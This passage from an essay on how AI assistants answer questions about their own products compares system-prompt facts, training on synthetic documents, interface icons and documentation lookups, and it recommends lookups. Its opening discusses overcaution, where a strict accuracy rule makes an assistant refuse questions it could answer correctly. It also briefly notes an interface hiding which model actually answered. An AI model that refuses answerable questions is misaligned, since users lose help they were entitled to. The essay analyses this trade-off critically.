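Another argument against a stricter standard is that it could make assistants refuse too often. Anthropic's rule against stating prices already has this drawback. If Claude would have been right nine times out of ten, ten refusals prevent one error and withhold nine correct answers. That isn't worth it when the user asks where a menu is, but it may be when they ask whether deleting a chat also deletes the memory of it. A lookup avoids most of this trade-off, so a stricter standard is a reason to look things up more than a reason to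 refuse.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, requires honesty but apparently doesn't specify how models should achieve it. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A question about a setting that doesn't exist contains such a premise.

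In October, OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values, as its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

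A model can meet the standard in OpenAI's Model Spec without searching if it admits that it isn't sure of a price, but not if it states a remembered price as though it were current. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, not a claim that its models already behave this way.

The October 2025 version of these rules also aims to protect OpenAI "from legal and reputational harm" (OpenAI, 2025). This aim usually favours accuracy, because wrong prices lead to complaints. It could conflict with accuracy when the true answer is that a competitor's plan is cheaper or that OpenAI made a mistake.

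Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude, which Mowshowitz describes as emphasising character and virtue where OpenAI relies on rules. An honest character might keep an assistant from overselling its vendor's products, but it does not give the assistant current information such as prices.

### Other remedies

The simplest alternative to a lookup is a short list of facts with a link, as in Anthropic's published prompts. It works in every chat that includes the prompt, adds no noticeable delay and can't fail because of a bad search. Staff can check every fact on the list, and the assistant avoids wrong prices by not quoting any. But users have to follow the link themselves, and some won't, as in the case of Moffatt, who had a link to the right page.

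A vendor can also train the facts into the model, usually with synthetic documents, which are training texts that a language model writes. Staff list the facts, and a model then writes thousands of documents that state or assume them, such as news articles, help pages, forum answers and sample code. The vendor continues training the assistant's model on these documents, normally mixed with ordinary text so that it doesn't lose other abilities. Variety helps because a model that saw one sentence many times might learn only to complete that sentence.

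The big advantage of this remedy is that the facts are available wherever the model is used, including through the API, where there may be no system prompt and no search. It can also affect tasks where nobody thinks to look anything up, such as writing code. Google did this with its SDK for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

But the developer has to repeat the training whenever the facts change. It can't delete an old price from the parameters as it would from a web page, so the new documents have to outweigh everything the model learned before. This can easily fail, as it mostly did when van Adrichem and colleagues tried to shift models' sense of the current year. Each model still in use also needs its own training run, followed by tests to check nothing else has changed. The training would never catch up with ChatGPT's release notes because they are updated too often.

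Training is better suited to facts that stay true, such as the model's name and the company that made it. It could also teach the model to look up a price or answer "I don't know," which would still be the right behavior after prices change.

As a remedy outside the chat, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an app could show its features as icons or in a standardised "specs sheet", a short list of what that deployment can do.

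Software can draw the icons from the same settings that turn the features on, so a language model can't make them up. O'Brien and colleagues think it may matter more to show which common features are missing, because people tend to overestimate what automated assistants can do. The user of the free chat page could have seen a crossed-out clock labelled "no reminders" before asking for one. OpenAI already tells ChatGPT users to check the icons in the input bar to see whether search is on.

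An interface can mislead too. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their GPT-5.4 Thinking limit, but did not list it as an option in the model picker. A picker shows the model the user chose, which is not always the one answering. Icons also can't explain a rule with conditions, such as how long the vendor keeps deleted chats.

### Which remedy for which question

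| Kind of question | Facts in the prompt, plus a link | Training the facts in | Showing it in the interface | Looking up the documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is speaking | Good, if the app inserts the right name | Fair, but a prompt can override it | Good, if the label shows the model that answered | Poor |
| What exists and how to use it | Good for main features, with a link for the steps | Fair for old, stable features | Good for features on the screen | Good |
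| Price, limits and availability | A link only | Poor | Good for the user's own plan and remaining usage | Good for general rules |
| How data is handled | A link only | Risky, since an old rule may persist | Good for the user's current settings | Good for the policy |
| What works in this session | Good, if the app lists the tools that are on | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Why something just happened | Poor, except for known causes | Poor | Good, if the app shows the error | Poor, except for known causes |

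These ratings are judgements, since no experiment has compared all four remedies on the same questions. But two of the ratings follow almost directly from how the remedies work. Documentation can't identify the model in a particular chat, and training can't keep up with price changes.

The interface does well in every row, but only if the vendor builds the display and the user looks at it. People who ask the assistant have often failed to find the answer on the screen, or are using voice and can't see a screen. The vendor could put the same information in the model's context, so that the assistant's answers match the icons. OpenAI stated in October 2025 that ChatGPT would "continue to tell users which model is active when asked", even as it automatically moved some conversations to other models. ChatGPT can only do this reliably if the software supplies the model's name.

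Labs should require a lookup for questions about their products' features, prices, limits and data handling whenever a search tool is available. The assistant should take the model's name and the list of working tools from its context, and it should explain a failure only if it has an error message or a documented cause. If it can't search, it should link to the relevant page and say that it hasn't read that page.

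Under this rule, an assistant asked "Does this app remember my past chats?" would read the vendor's help page for the rules on each plan, then check whether it has a tool for searching old chats, and tell the user where to find the memory switch.
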